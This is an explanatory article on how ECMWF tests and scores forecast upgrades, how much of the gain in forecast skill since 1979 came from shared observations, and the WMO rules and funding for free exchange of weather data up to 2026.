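Most improvements to the model begin with an error in its forecasts. Suppose forecasters in Finland notice that the model forecasts temperatures that are too high on clear winter nights, and a researcher thinks the cause is the way it treats snow. The researcher changes that part of the model and reruns forecasts for past dates with both the old and new versions. If the results are promising, staff combine the change with others into a candidate for the next upgrade. They run the candidate beside the operational system on current weather and compare their scores. Managers then adopt the upgrade or send back the parts that made forecasts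 worse.

The test needs many forecasts because the gain from one change is usually small compared with day-to-day variation. Suppose the new version reduces the average error by 1 per cent, but the difference between the two versions typically varies by 10 percentage points from day to day. After $n$ independent days, the uncertainty in the average difference is $10/\sqrt{n}$ points. The gain takes 400 days to reach twice that uncertainty, and longer in practice because the weather on neighbouring days is similar. Testing only on current weather would therefore delay an upgrade like this by more than a year. The archive of past cases lets researchers do most of the test in advance and cover every season.

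They also need to agree on what counts as better. According to ECMWF's *Fifty years of meeting users' needs*, the centre and its members chose a short list of headline scores in the 2010s. One is the anomaly correlation for the height of the 500-millibar pressure level. Another judges the ensemble's temperature forecasts at a lower level, using the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - H(x - y)\right)^2 dx$$

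Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than $x$, $y$ is the temperature that occurred, and $H$ is 0 when $x$ is below $y$ and 1 when it is above. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single value, the score is the size of the error in degrees.

Take two small ensembles of two forecasts each. Both have an average of 19°C, but one is much more confident:

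| Ensemble | Score if 19°C occurs | Score if 25°C occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C and 20°C | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 14°C and 24°C | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A more confident ensemble scores better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Over many days, forecasters get the best score by giving the probabilities they actually believe. ECMWF publishes the result as a skill score.

Scores can still mislead people choosing between two versions of a model. A detailed model may correctly predict a violent storm but put it 30 kilometres too far east. It then loses points twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it did not. A blurred forecast of moderate rain over the whole area may score better, although a flood forecaster would prefer the detailed one. The centre has therefore developed measures that are fairer to detailed models and added scores for surface weather and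 extreme events.

The checks continue after an upgrade. Staff report on the latest forecasts every weekday, discuss them across the centre once a week, and review the past season every quarter. Forecasters from the member countries have also met each year since 1980 to give their own view, which helps catch errors that don't show up in an average score.

ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits Cycle 49r1, an upgrade in use throughout 2025, with improving the ensemble's scores for the upper air outside the tropics more than any other single upgrade since 2011. In February 2025 the centre also put a machine-learned model into daily use. Its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of the physics-based forecast. The centre still runs the physics-based system as well, for that system's finer grid and treatment of the ocean.

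### Comparing one centre with another

Two centres can compare their scores only if they calculate them the same way. In the four-town example above, a small difference in the formula changed the anomaly correlation from 0.67 to 0.65, and the gap between two leading centres may be no larger. The choice of region, grid and seasonal average also affects the result.

WMO procedures prescribe a standard set of scores for global forecasts. The participating centres calculate them by the same rules and send them to ECMWF, the WMO's lead centre for this work, which publishes them side by side. However, each centre usually scores its forecasts against its own analysis. A model that is always slightly too cold over the Pacific will also produce an analysis that is too cold there, which hides part of the error. The standard set therefore also includes scores against balloon soundings, which do not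 depend on any centre's model.

ECMWF therefore both publishes the comparison and competes in it. The fixed rules limit how far it can favour itself, and other centres can check their own results.

ECMWF has led these comparisons for medium-range forecasts in most years. The Met Office's global model has usually been close behind, and the main American model somewhat further back. The gaps between the three are small compared with the progress each has made since the 1980s.

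### Does pooling explain the lead?

The World Weather Watch gives every global centre much the same observations, so better access to data can explain little of ECMWF's lead. The lead must come mainly from how well ECMWF turns those observations into an analysis and a forecast.

A large budget and an early start were not enough to keep the United States ahead of ECMWF. It could easily afford a centre of the same quality, it was producing global forecasts five years before ECMWF, and American laboratories supplied ECMWF's first models. For most of ECMWF's members, though, pooling was the only way to have such a centre, because no small European country would spend that much on global forecasting. In 2019 the members contributed £48 million, outside bodies added £54.7 million for research and other work, and sales brought in £10.2 million, according to ECMWF figures reproduced by Copernical,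 a website about the space industry. Total operating revenue had reached £189 million by 2024, according to ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account for 2024*.

Computing power mattered most at the beginning, when few forecasters had a Cray-1. A centre with twice its rival's computing power can make its grid boxes only about a fifth narrower. Halving their width quadruples their number and requires time steps half as long, so the calculation takes eight times as much computing even with the same number of layers. The centre could instead use the extra power for a larger ensemble or a better analysis, but all three uses also depend on good research.

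In 1985 the centre's scientific advisers listed the reasons for its success, including the supercomputers and the steady support of the member states, both of which came from pooling. They also named a single clear objective, excellent scientists, the freedom of a new organisation to choose its own methods, and a small staff in which researchers worked next to forecasters. A national government could in principle create these last four. The advisers were not neutral, but their list fits the American case, where money was available but the weather service had many other duties.

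Pooling made it easier for ECMWF to keep its narrow focus on medium-range forecasting, because its members went on issuing local forecasts and public warnings. A national service has to do both kinds of work, and each new regional or hurricane model competes with its global model for staff and computing time.

The evidence on staffing is more mixed. The centre stayed small for a long time. It was planned for about 150 staff and had about 160 in 2005. But about ten scientists left each year and newcomers replaced them, which Woods regards as a strength because they brought fresh ideas. The centre's size, funding and purpose stayed stable, and its member states provided a steady supply of trained people.

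The Met Office is the best comparison for judging how much pooling adds. Britain helps fund ECMWF and hosts its headquarters, but also runs its own global model using the same observations. The small gap in accuracy between the two centres' forecasts suggests that a capable national centre can forecast nearly as well without pooling. But the comparison is imperfect because the Met Office can draw on research and training that ECMWF's other members help fund.

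The centre's more recent history partly tests whether it needed to stay small and keep to one task. Amendments to the Convention in 2010 added monitoring of the whole Earth system to its mandate and allowed it to take on work that others pay for. By 2019 outside funding exceeded the members' contributions, and by 2025 the centre had 578 staff in three countries. Its physics-based forecasting system still had its best upgrade in over a decade, which suggests that the narrow mandate mattered more for building the centre than for keeping it in the lead.

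## How much of the improvement came from shared observations, 1979 to today

ECMWF issued its first forecasts in 1979, the year of the Global Weather Experiment, so its archive of scores covers almost the whole period in which forecasters have had observations from most of the planet. Observations, models, methods and computers improved together during that time. Researchers have tried to separate these causes mainly by running one fixed forecasting system on observations from different years, or by removing some of the observations from a current system.

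### The record since 1981

*Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) introduced the best-known chart of this progress, and Riishojgaard and colleagues extended it to 2021. The chart plots the anomaly correlation for the height of the 500-millibar level, for forecasts three, five and seven days ahead in each hemisphere outside the tropics.

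In the early 1980s, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were almost two days behind those for the Northern Hemisphere. Simmons (2003), in *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction*, notes that a three-day forecast for the south scored only a little better than a five-day forecast for the north, and a five-day forecast only a little better than a seven-day one. Southern forecasts then improved faster than northern ones for about 20 years. By 2003 they had nearly caught up, and forecasts for the two hemispheres have improved together since.

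Three-day forecasts now score about 0.97, measured as the correlation between predicted and actual pressure patterns. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* calls this an accuracy of 97 per cent, but it does not mean that 97 of every 100 rain forecasts are right. Forecasters usually call scores above 0.8 "highly accurate". Five-day forecasts reached that level by the early 2000s. Seven-day forecasts were reaching it in 2024, and ten-day forecasts were still short of it.

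In the 1960s and 1970s, the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by more than 400 nautical miles (740 kilometres) on average. The average error is now below 80 nautical miles (150 kilometres).

ECMWF's scores were still improving in 2025. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error of six-day forecasts was the lowest so far in both hemispheres. Slightly more persistent weather probably helped in the south, but the error also fell in the north, where the weather had become more changeable. Another measure, the number of days before the anomaly correlation drops below 0.8, showed no clear gain that year because it varies so much with the weather.

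ECMWF's machine-learned model is the newest addition to the chart. *Missing pieces in a weather forecasting puzzle?* (Forbes, 2026) puts it half a forecast day ahead of the physics-based model. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes further upgrades to both models.

### Running one system on the observations of every year

A reanalysis provides the cleanest test of what observations contributed. The comparison has four steps:

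1. Researchers take the analysis for each past date from the reanalysis.
2. They start a forecast from each analysis, always with the same model. With ERA5, they did this twice a day for every day from January 1950 to June 2021.
3. They score each forecast against the later analysis for the time it was meant to predict.
4. They compare these scores with those of the operational forecasts, the ones that ECMWF actually issued at the time.

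The rerun forecasts use the same software and grid for 1950 and 2021, so any improvement in them must come from the observations or from a run of more predictable weather. The operational forecasts benefited from the same new observations and also from better models, methods and computers. Their extra improvement reflects everything other than the observations.

Suppose, with invented scores for a five-day forecast, that the results look like this:

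| | Observations of 1980 | Observations of today |
|---|---|---|
| System of 1980 | 0.65 | Unknown |
| System of today | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The operational score rose from 0.65 to 0.88, a gain of 0.23. Newer observations add 0.08 to the modern system's score, which leaves 0.15 for everything else. But the split depends on how the 1980 system would have scored with today's observations, which nobody can test properly because the old software could not read most modern satellite instruments. If that score were only 0.68, the observations would add just 0.03 without a better system to use them, and the remaining 0.20 would come from improving the system. Part of the gain came from observations and methods together.

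Simmons made the comparison with ERA-40, an earlier reanalysis that applied a system from 2001 to observations from 1957 to 2002. For the Northern Hemisphere, the forecasts this system made from even the late-1950s observations were considerably better than the ones ECMWF issued in 1980. Simmons concludes that observations had improved northern forecasts since 1980, but that better models and data assimilation had improved them more.

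The ERA5 reruns improve fairly steadily after 1979 as observations become more plentiful and accurate, but Riishojgaard and colleagues attribute the gains in operational forecasts during the 1980s and 1990s mainly to better modelling and better use of the data.

Reruns also help to separate real progress from changes in how predictable the weather is. Around 2011 ECMWF's operational scores stopped rising. Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues (2013) found in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* that scores from a fixed reanalysis system fell over the same months, so the weather had probably become harder to predict and the operational system was still improving. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* uses ERA5 in the same way, and its chart shows a clear rise from 2009 to 2025.

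The method has two weaknesses. First, researchers assemble the archive afterwards, so it can contain data that forecasters did not have at the time. For ERA-40, for example, the European satellite agency EUMETSAT reprocessed images from 1982 to 1988 to extract additional winds. Second, the method understates the importance of observations. Scientists use past observations to find errors in their models and to test every upgrade, so shared data also contributed to the gains that the comparison credits to better models.

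### Australia, New Zealand and Europe around 1979

Riishojgaard and colleagues show the rerun forecasts for Europe and the region around Australia and New Zealand, because both regions had enough balloon stations before the satellite era to score the forecasts reliably.

For Australia and New Zealand, the rerun forecasts were poor in the 1950s and 1960s and improved somewhat in the 1970s. Their accuracy then jumped around 1979 and stayed at the higher level. The forecasting system was the same before and after the jump, so the cause was the new satellites, buoys and aircraft reports of the Global Weather Experiment and the observations that continued after it. Simmons, whose ERA-40 results contain the same jump, also found that very short forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere suddenly began to match surface pressure readings better at the start of 1979.

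The rerun forecasts for Europe changed much less, because those from before 1979 were already closer to the later standard. They had improved in the 1950s, when more balloon stations opened and weather ships took up fixed positions in the Atlantic, and again in the 1970s, with the first satellite measurements of temperature at different heights. From 1979 on, the rerun forecasts for the two regions were about equally good.

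This difference fits the geography. Weather generally reaches Europe from the Atlantic and North America, where balloons already measured the air, but it reaches Australia and New Zealand across oceans that almost nobody observed. The west coast of North America had a similar problem in 1958. The reanalysis had to make especially large corrections there because errors grew undetected over the Pacific until the air reached the first balloon stations.

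The newer sources also more than made up for a decline in balloon soundings. The ERA-40 archive contains 45,478 soundings for March 1958 and 36,312 for March 1997, a fall of 20 per cent. Forecasts improved anyway, though individual soundings also became more accurate.

### Models, methods and computing power

The reruns leave three causes in one category. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, separated them further with a simple model of how forecast errors grow. A standard form of it is

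$$\frac{dE}{dt} = (\alpha E + \beta)\left(1 - \frac{E}{E_\infty}\right)$$

where $E$ is the error, $\alpha$ the rate at which existing errors grow, $\beta$ the new error that an imperfect model adds each day, and $E_\infty$ the ceiling that the error reaches once the forecast is no better than a random weather map. Better observations and data assimilation reduce the error at the start, while a better weather model reduces $\beta$.

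The two kinds of improvement leave different traces. Take a starting error of 10 metres in the height of the 500-millibar level, a growth rate of 0.4 per day and a model error of 5 metres per day, and ignore the ceiling:

| | Error after 12 hours | Error after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 15 m | 62 m |
| Half the starting error | 9 m | 46 m |
| Half the model error | 14 m | 48 m |

Both improvements help the three-day forecast by a similar amount, but only a better start helps the 12-hour forecast much. Researchers can therefore estimate which improvement took place by looking at how the error grows with forecast length.

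Källén and Magnusson found that over 30 years, better models contributed most to the improvement. Better starting conditions made a large contribution around 2000, and new observations made a smaller one. But their reruns began in the satellite era, so they missed the jump of 1979, and they covered only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics.

The gain around 2000 came partly from a new method. David Burridge, a former director of ECMWF, writes in an anniversary book, ECMWF (2025), that the centre's forecasts improved through most of the 1980s, but by the end of the decade the gains were small and some council members had begun to question the research programme. In November 1997 the centre introduced four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var. The older method used all the observations from the surrounding six hours to correct a short forecast at a single moment. 4D-Var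 instead adjusts the starting conditions of the short forecast until its whole course fits the observations at the times they were made. For example, if successive satellite passes show a band of moist air moving east, the system can infer the wind that moved it.

Simmons lists the ten upgrades from 1997 to 2003 that most improved one-day forecasts in trials. Half of them changed mainly one thing:

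| Upgrade | Error reduction, north | Error reduction, south |
|---|---|---|
| 4D-Var (November 1997) | 0.47 m | 1.77 m |
| Higher resolution in the stratosphere (March 1999) | 0.37 m | 0.44 m |
| Direct use of readings from microwave satellite instruments (May 1999) | 0.22 m | 0.90 m |
| Longer 4D-Var window and related refinements (September 2000) | 0.42 m | 0.65 m |
| Finer grid (November 2000) | 0.80 m | 0.66 m |
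| Five upgrades that combined several changes | 3.01 m | 5.46 m |
| Total | 5.29 m | 9.88 m |

The finer grid contributed 15 per cent of the northern total and 7 per cent of the southern one. The two 4D-Var upgrades contributed 17 and 24 per cent. Most of the gain came from upgrades that combined new data, new methods and a better model, so ECMWF's trials cannot fully separate their contributions. The trials do rule out luck as the main explanation, because operational forecast errors fell by about as much as expected from the trial results.

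Computing power has no row of its own because it helps only through what scientists do with it. In 2001, ECMWF's operational system and ERA-40 had much the same observations and similar software, but the operational system used 4D-Var and grid boxes a little under 40 kilometres wide, compared with about 125 kilometres for ERA-40. Both 4D-Var and the finer grid needed a fast computer. ERA-40's forecasts were about as good as the operational system's had been in 1998 or 1999, so the extra computing and the newer method together were worth two or three years of progress.

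Comparisons between centres also hold the observations roughly constant. In the winter of 2002–03, ECMWF's forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere were about 12 hours ahead of the Met Office's. ECMWF waited several hours longer for late data, but its tests with earlier deadlines indicated that most of the lead came from its forecasting system.

The machine-learned model's half-day lead over the physics-based model is a recent gain of the same kind, since both start from the same analysis. However, its training on ERA5 also depended on shared observations.

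### Leaving out one type of observation

A data denial experiment asks what today's forecasts would lose without a particular source. Bormann, Lawrence and Farnan (2019), in *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system*, ran ECMWF's system for eight months, from June to September 2016 and from December 2017 to March 2018. One run used all observations, and each of five others left out one type. Four of the types were:

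| Type left out | Share of all observations | Rise in three-day error, north | Rise in three-day error, south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, ground stations, buoys and aircraft | About 10% | 10% | 2–3% |
| Microwave satellite instruments | 25% | 6% | 11% |
| Infrared satellite instruments | 57% | Under 6% | 2–3% |
| Bending of GPS signals in the atmosphere | Under 10% | Under 6% | 2–3% |

The fifth type, winds from the movement of clouds in satellite images, mattered most for short forecasts of the wind, especially in the tropics.

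The largest losses in each hemisphere, 10 and 11 per cent, amount to six or seven hours of forecast range at day three. Without microwave data, a three-day forecast for the southern hemisphere would be about as good as a current forecast for three days and six hours ahead.

The number of observations is a poor guide to their value. Infrared instruments supplied more than half the total, but they flew on only four satellites, and the system could use their data mostly in cloud-free areas. Microwave instruments can measure through cloud, and many more satellites carried them, so they rarely left a region unobserved for long. Balloons, stations and aircraft measure wind and temperature directly. Chambon, Mahfouf and colleagues (2023), in *Global Observing System Experiments within the Météo-France 4D-Var Data Assimilation System*, found a similar pattern at the French weather service. Over six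 months from October 2019, aircraft, balloons and ground stations supplied only 7 per cent of the 40 million daily observations, but their measurements were still important, particularly in the Northern Hemisphere.

These percentages understate what each source is worth, because the remaining sources partly make up for the one researchers remove. Suppose a short forecast and two instruments all estimate the same temperature, each with an independent error of 1 degree. Combining all three gives an error of 0.58 degrees. Removing either instrument raises the error by 22 per cent, to 0.71 degrees. Removing both raises it by 73 per cent, to 1 degree, which is far more than the two separate increases added together.

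Bormann and colleagues saw this in their own system. When they left out both the microwave and infrared data, forecast accuracy fell by more than the sum of the losses from leaving out each one alone. The experiment somewhat exaggerated the damage, because they did not adjust the system to give more weight to the remaining observations when its short forecasts became less reliable. But the overlap is real, so adding up the rows of such a table does not give the value of all observations.

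The reference used to score a forecast can reverse the result. Without data from balloons, stations, buoys and aircraft, 12-hour forecasts of high-altitude wind over the Northern Hemisphere were 8 per cent worse when scored against balloon readings, but appeared 12 per cent better when scored against the experiment's own later analyses. With fewer observations to correct it, each analysis stayed closer to the short forecast, which made the forecast appear more accurate. Bormann and colleagues therefore scored short forecasts against observations. From about day three or four, the choice matters much less because the forecast errors are far larger than the errors in the analysis.

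The results also apply to only one system at one time. Ten years earlier, satellite data on humidity and cloud had added little to forecasts a few days ahead. These data became more valuable as more instruments went into orbit and ECMWF learned to use their readings in cloudy areas.

### The loss of aircraft data in 2020

In spring 2020 the pandemic removed much of the aircraft data used in operational weather forecasting. ECMWF had been using about 600,000 aircraft reports a day, and by late April it was receiving fewer than 150,000.

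The first warnings about losing aircraft data came from data denial experiments. ECMWF's *Drop in aircraft observations could have impact on weather forecasts* reported that without any aircraft data, 12-hour temperature forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere were more than 9 per cent worse at cruising altitude. MPR News (2020) cited ECMWF figures showing that forecasts worsened by up to 15 per cent for wind and temperature at those heights, but only by up to 3 per cent for surface pressure.

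Chen (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast*, then compared forecasts for March to May 2020 with those for the same months of 2017 to 2019, and reported that surface weather forecasts had become much less accurate over regions with busy air traffic. Chen also found that forecasts for remote regions had worsened and that the loss of accuracy was greater in longer forecasts. Forecasts for Western Europe, which has many other observations, worsened less. AGU told the public in a press release, *Reduction in commercial flights due to COVID-19*, that forecasts had become less accurate.

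Scientists at ECMWF, the Met Office and the American and Australian weather services disputed this. They found that three-day forecasts from eight centres scored within the normal range for the season. Forecast skill varies so much from year to year that comparing a few months cannot isolate the effect of aircraft data. The American model that Chen examined also had a major upgrade in June 2019, which complicated the comparison.

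The most serious problem with Chen's finding was the pattern of the errors. In data denial experiments, aircraft data matter most at cruising altitude and in the first day of a forecast, and their effect then fades. Chen looked only at surface weather and found an effect that grew further into the forecast, which looks more like the result of a spring when the weather was hard to predict.

Other sources had also filled part of the gap. Ingleby, Burrows and Healy describe in *Coordinated response mitigates loss of aircraft-based weather data* how European weather services and private companies worked together to limit the damage. Some European stations launched extra balloons, and companies provided data for free. Satellites kept working normally, and ECMWF began using several new satellite sources that year, including one that measured wind with a laser. The remaining aircraft also helped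 more than their number suggests. In American tests reported in Inside Science's *When COVID-19 Emptied the Skies This Spring*, removing 80 per cent of aircraft data harmed forecasts less than 80 per cent as much as removing all of it.

ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* shows that its overall scores continued to rise, but this doesn't prove that losing aircraft reports was harmless. Upgrades in June 2019 and June 2020 explain the rise, and the scores might have been higher still with a normal number of flights. Short-range forecasts of high-altitude wind and temperature were very probably somewhat worse than they would have been. The difference was too small to detect without rerunning the same months with all the missing reports, which is impossible because the aircraft never flew.

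### The value of free exchange itself

All these experiments measure the value of observations, not the value of a policy of sharing them freely. To measure the policy's value, researchers would first have to work out which data each centre would lack without it. If other countries stopped sharing, ECMWF would still have data from its members' stations and Europe's satellites, and could buy or barter for some of the rest. An experiment without any foreign data would therefore exaggerate the effect of ending free exchange. But it would also be based on the existing stations and satellites, and governments might have built fewer of them if they had expected no data in return.

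The 1979 jump is ambiguous in the same way, because the observations that caused it were both new and shared, and the reruns use an archive that combines everyone's data. If the United States had kept its satellite readings to itself, forecasts made in Washington could have improved while those made in Melbourne stayed poor. A rerun from the full archive would give the same result in either case.

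ECMWF came closer to testing one country's contribution when it measured the combined effect of five Chinese satellite instruments from September 2019 to February 2020. The instruments improved its short forecasts, especially for humidity and the upper air. ECMWF already had dozens of other satellite instruments, so a country with fewer sources would probably have gained more from the same data.

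## Rules for free exchange and the gaps that remain, 1980s to 2026

The free exchange that supplies these observations nearly ended in 1995. Weather services had shared data for free for more than a century, but in the 1980s some governments began to expect their services to earn money, and selling data was an obvious way to do so. The dispute ended with a rule on which data every country must share for free. Governments replaced it with a broader policy in 2021, and many countries still fall far short of its requirements, mostly because they cannot afford the stations.

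### Why some services began to sell data

In the 1980s several governments were privatising public services or running them commercially. Britain made the Met Office an executive agency in 1990, and New Zealand turned its forecasting service into a state-owned company in 1992. Riishojgaard and colleagues note that some countries started charging for data that researchers had received for free.

Governments had a reasonable case for charging for weather data. Taxpayers pay for the stations, while airlines, broadcasters and oil companies profit from the readings, so a government could fairly ask those companies to cover part of the cost. The income might also protect a network from budget cuts.

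Services that sold forecasts also worried about foreign competitors. The US government gave its weather data to anyone, and a large private forecasting industry had grown up around that data. If European services kept sending all their observations to Washington, an American company could use them to sell forecasts in Europe, competing with the services that had paid for them. Poorer countries similarly feared competition from the large European services. A small weather service may have only an airport and a port as paying customers, and it could lose both to a foreign forecaster.

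Opponents replied that supplying one more user costs almost nothing, so any price that turns users away wastes the data. Suppose five large firms would each gain $500,000 a year from a set of observations, and fifty small firms would each gain $20,000. The weather service earns the most by charging each firm $500,000, which brings in $2.5 million. The small firms then go without, and the country loses the $1 million a year they would have gained. A price of $20,000 would serve every firm but bring in only $1.1 million.

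They also feared that if they charged their neighbours, their neighbours would charge them in return, and every service needs far more data than it produces. If 100 services contributed equally, each would receive 99 times as much as it gave. Fees between them would mostly cancel out, but the poorest services could not pay and would leave the exchange.

### The 1995 Congress

*Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* (Zillman, 2019) describes the negotiations. In 1991 the WMO's Congress, the meeting of all its members, tried to find a solution by distinguishing "basic" from "special" weather services. The Executive Council, a smaller body that meets between congresses, continued the work but soon split between members who wanted to keep free exchange and those who favoured selling data or saw no politically realistic way to prevent it. A working group drafted several compromises,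 but none satisfied both sides.

The next Congress opened on 30 May 1995 and almost immediately handed the problem to a subgroup that any delegation could join. The subgroup worked late into the night for weeks. Delegates checked how each proposed wording would affect their own disputes with neighbouring services, or with companies and universities at home. At one point they seemed likely to run out of time, which could have left the exchange without an agreed basis.

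The subgroup finally put together a single draft with four annexes, printed as a "pink" document, and sent it to the full Congress without the usual committee discussion. On 21 June the president, Zou Jingmeng, invited comments, and nobody spoke. As Zou declared the resolution adopted, the New Zealand delegate, Neil Gordon, asked for the floor to award bottles of New Zealand wine to the main figures in the dispute.

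Zillman was Australia's representative and the WMO's first vice-president at the time and strongly supported free exchange. His account of how close the system came to collapse therefore comes from someone who helped to save it. Riishojgaard and colleagues also write of a possible "data war", but Zillman is one of those colleagues. The resolution is better evidence that the threat was real, because members on both sides agreed to a text that names commercialisation as a risk to free exchange.

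### Essential and additional data

The text of Resolution 40 that WMO sent its members distinguishes essential data, which members "shall" provide free and without restriction, from additional data, which they "should" also provide. "Free" means that members may charge for copying and delivery but not for the data themselves.

The essential category was meant to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres and six to twelve hours. It included:

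- readings every six hours from an agreed network of surface stations in each region
- all available reports from balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys
- monthly reports from stations chosen to represent the climate
- severe weather warnings, and the forecasts that world and regional centres had a duty to distribute
- whatever satellite data the WMO and the satellite operators agreed on

This left most surface readings outside the guarantee in countries with dense networks. Suppose a country has 200 stations that report every hour, and 30 of them belong to the agreed regional network. The country produces 4,800 readings a day, but only 120 of them, or 2.5 per cent, are essential, at four a day from each of the 30 stations.

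A country could place conditions on the commercial re-export of the rest. If France supplied hourly readings to Canada on these terms, a Canadian company could use them in Canada but not sell them in Brazil or back in France. Universities and other researchers were to have free access to both categories for non-commercial work.

The negotiators also set rules for forecasts made with restricted readings. Weather services could distribute the output of global models regardless of any conditions on the original data, but a product kept those conditions if someone could easily extract the restricted readings from it. Services could sell forecasts from regional models abroad unless an affected country objected. The compromise protected local markets for data while leaving global forecasting largely unaffected.

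The resolution ended the immediate crisis, but Zillman recalls that members spent much of the following decade working out what it meant. Its negotiators did not try to write free exchange into the WMO's Convention because they were too afraid of reopening the argument. Separate resolutions later covered water and climate data, but neither required members to share anything.

### The Unified Data Policy of 2021

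In October 2021 the Congress replaced all three resolutions with one. In the new policy, WMO (2021) kept the two categories but renamed and extended them:

| | Resolution 40 (1995) | Unified Data Policy (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Members "shall" share freely | Essential data | Core data |
| Members "should" share | Additional data | Recommended data |
| Possible conditions on the second category | Limits on commercial re-export | Licences or other conditions on use |
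| Subjects | Weather and climate | Weather, climate, water, air composition, ice and snow, oceans and space weather |
| Where the detailed list is | An annex to the resolution | Technical regulations, which the Congress can update separately |
| Intended participants | Mainly national weather services | Also other public bodies, universities and companies |

The most useful change is probably the separate list of core data. Members can now add a type of data to it by amending a technical regulation, without another argument about whether data should be free. In 1995, changing the essential category would have meant renegotiating the whole agreement.

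Core data also include observations that public bodies obtain from others. If a weather service buys core data from a private satellite company, it must share them with every other member. The company may then lose its other government customers, so it will probably ask a higher price.

The policy created few immediate duties. In a guide written before the vote, WMO (2021) explained that the policy would not in principle require members to exchange anything new, because the obligations are in the technical regulations. The policy set no deadline and left implementation to the members. WMO also acknowledged in the guide that countries were applying the old rules very inconsistently.

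Governments kept their right to decide what to share. They recognised this right without qualification in 1995, but the 2021 text applies it to governments that have "done their utmost" to carry out the Congress's decisions. The text also states that exchange cannot last without reciprocity.

### The Global Basic Observing Network

Observation coverage had been shrinking for 20 years in many parts of the world, especially in developing countries, and a duty to share data does not help where none are collected. At the same meeting in 2021, members therefore adopted rules for a Global Basic Observing Network, which set a minimum number of stations and required members to exchange the readings.

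EUCOS, the observing programme of Europe's weather services, quotes the rule for surface stations on land. These stations must measure air pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and, where relevant, snow depth. They must be no more than 200 kilometres apart, though 100 kilometres is recommended, and must report every hour. For balloon stations, the required spacing is 500 kilometres, with two launches a day.

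With a spacing of 200 kilometres, each surface station covers 40,000 square kilometres. Madagascar has an area of about 587,000 square kilometres, so it needs roughly 15 surface stations. It also needs two or three balloon stations. The recommended spacing for surface stations is half as wide, which would take four times as many, or almost 60.

These are modest numbers for a country of that size, but the stations must work all the time. The rules require hourly surface reports, whereas Resolution 40 guaranteed only one every six hours, so fifteen surface stations have to send 360 reports a day. Three balloon stations use almost 2,200 balloons and instrument packages a year.

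### How many countries comply

A station complies only if its readings reach the international exchange often enough. A station that works perfectly but stores its readings on a local computer counts as missing, and so does one that loses its internet connection too often.

SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) gives these figures from the WMO's baseline assessment:

| Countries | What the assessment counted | Result |
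|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries and small island states | Share of required surface stations that comply | 9% |
| Least developed countries and small island states | Share of required balloon stations that comply | 13% |
| Pacific islands | Share of surface stations that comply | About 10% |
| Pacific islands | Balloon stations that comply | 6 |
| 39 fragile and conflict-affected states | Surface stations that report | 7 |

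Data sharing has improved recently in ways a baseline can miss. WMO's *Early Warnings for All in Focus* (2025) reports that the number of compliant stations in the least developed countries tripled in two years, although none of these countries yet has as many as it needs. Worldwide, the number of surface stations sharing data has grown by about a fifth since 2019, and the number of daily observations by about 60 per cent.

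But the total started very small, so it is still small after tripling. Rwanda, one of the success stories, went from one compliant surface station to four. In July 2026 WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) reported that nearly 90 per cent of required observations were still missing across 77 of the poorest countries and small island states.

Part of the problem is getting reports from existing stations. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS, 2026) checked 40 climate stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories from April 2025 to March 2026. Each had to send one report a month. The monitoring system received 246 of the 480 reports, or 51 per cent. Stations in the basic network are supposed to report every hour, which is much harder with the same staff shortages and poor connections.

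Sharing data also takes reliable internet, data systems and electricity, so money for instruments alone would not solve the problem. About 12 per cent of the WMO's members have internet connections slower than 10 megabits per second, and a fifth still manage their data by hand. Power cuts used to stop forecasters in Madagascar from receiving data, until a solar-powered centre allowed them to work 24 hours a day.

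### How poorer countries pay for stations

The third decision of October 2021 was to back a fund for these countries, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF). The WMO, the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme set it up, and it began work in July 2022. It gives grants rather than loans because most of the benefit of a new station goes to people in other countries.

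Support comes in three phases:

1. **Readiness.** An experienced weather service helps the country to count its missing stations and plan how to fill the gaps. Finland, for example, advises Bhutan, and Nigeria advises Niger.
2. **Investment.** The fund pays for new and repaired stations, training and data connections. A development bank or UN agency manages the money.
3. **Compliance.** The fund helps with running costs, and payments depend on the data the country actually shares.

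The third phase addresses an old weakness of weather aid, which often paid for equipment but not for the supplies and repairs to keep it running. A government that is paid for each year of successful reporting has a reason to maintain its stations. This phase has hardly been tested, because most countries are still preparing or building.

By April 2026 the fund was supporting 61 countries in the first phase, and 23 had moved on to the second, the investment phase. It had approved $126 million for investment in those 23, an average of about $5.5 million each. Africa was to receive $64.6 million of this, Asia and the Pacific $52.1 million, and Latin America and the Caribbean $9.3 million. Three more countries had joined the investment phase by July.

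Building the stations has often been slow. In the Solomon Islands, teams first had to clear unexploded bombs from the Second World War. Inspectors in Mozambique rejected one site because a nearby building shaded it. In Cabo Verde, floods in August 2025 damaged existing stations.

Money limits the fund even more. Twelve donors had pledged $152.5 million, led by Norway with $29.2 million. After the $126 million for investment and $9.2 million for readiness, about $17 million remained before overheads were deducted. In February 2025 the fund postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia because it lacked resources, and it approved them a year later. More than 100 countries have asked for help, and the fund says it needs another $150 million by 2027.

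It hopes to raise part of this through a bond. Investors would provide money up front, and donors would repay them over many years, with contributions tied to independently verified results. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reports a target of $200 million by the end of 2026, which would bring 30 countries up to the required standard.

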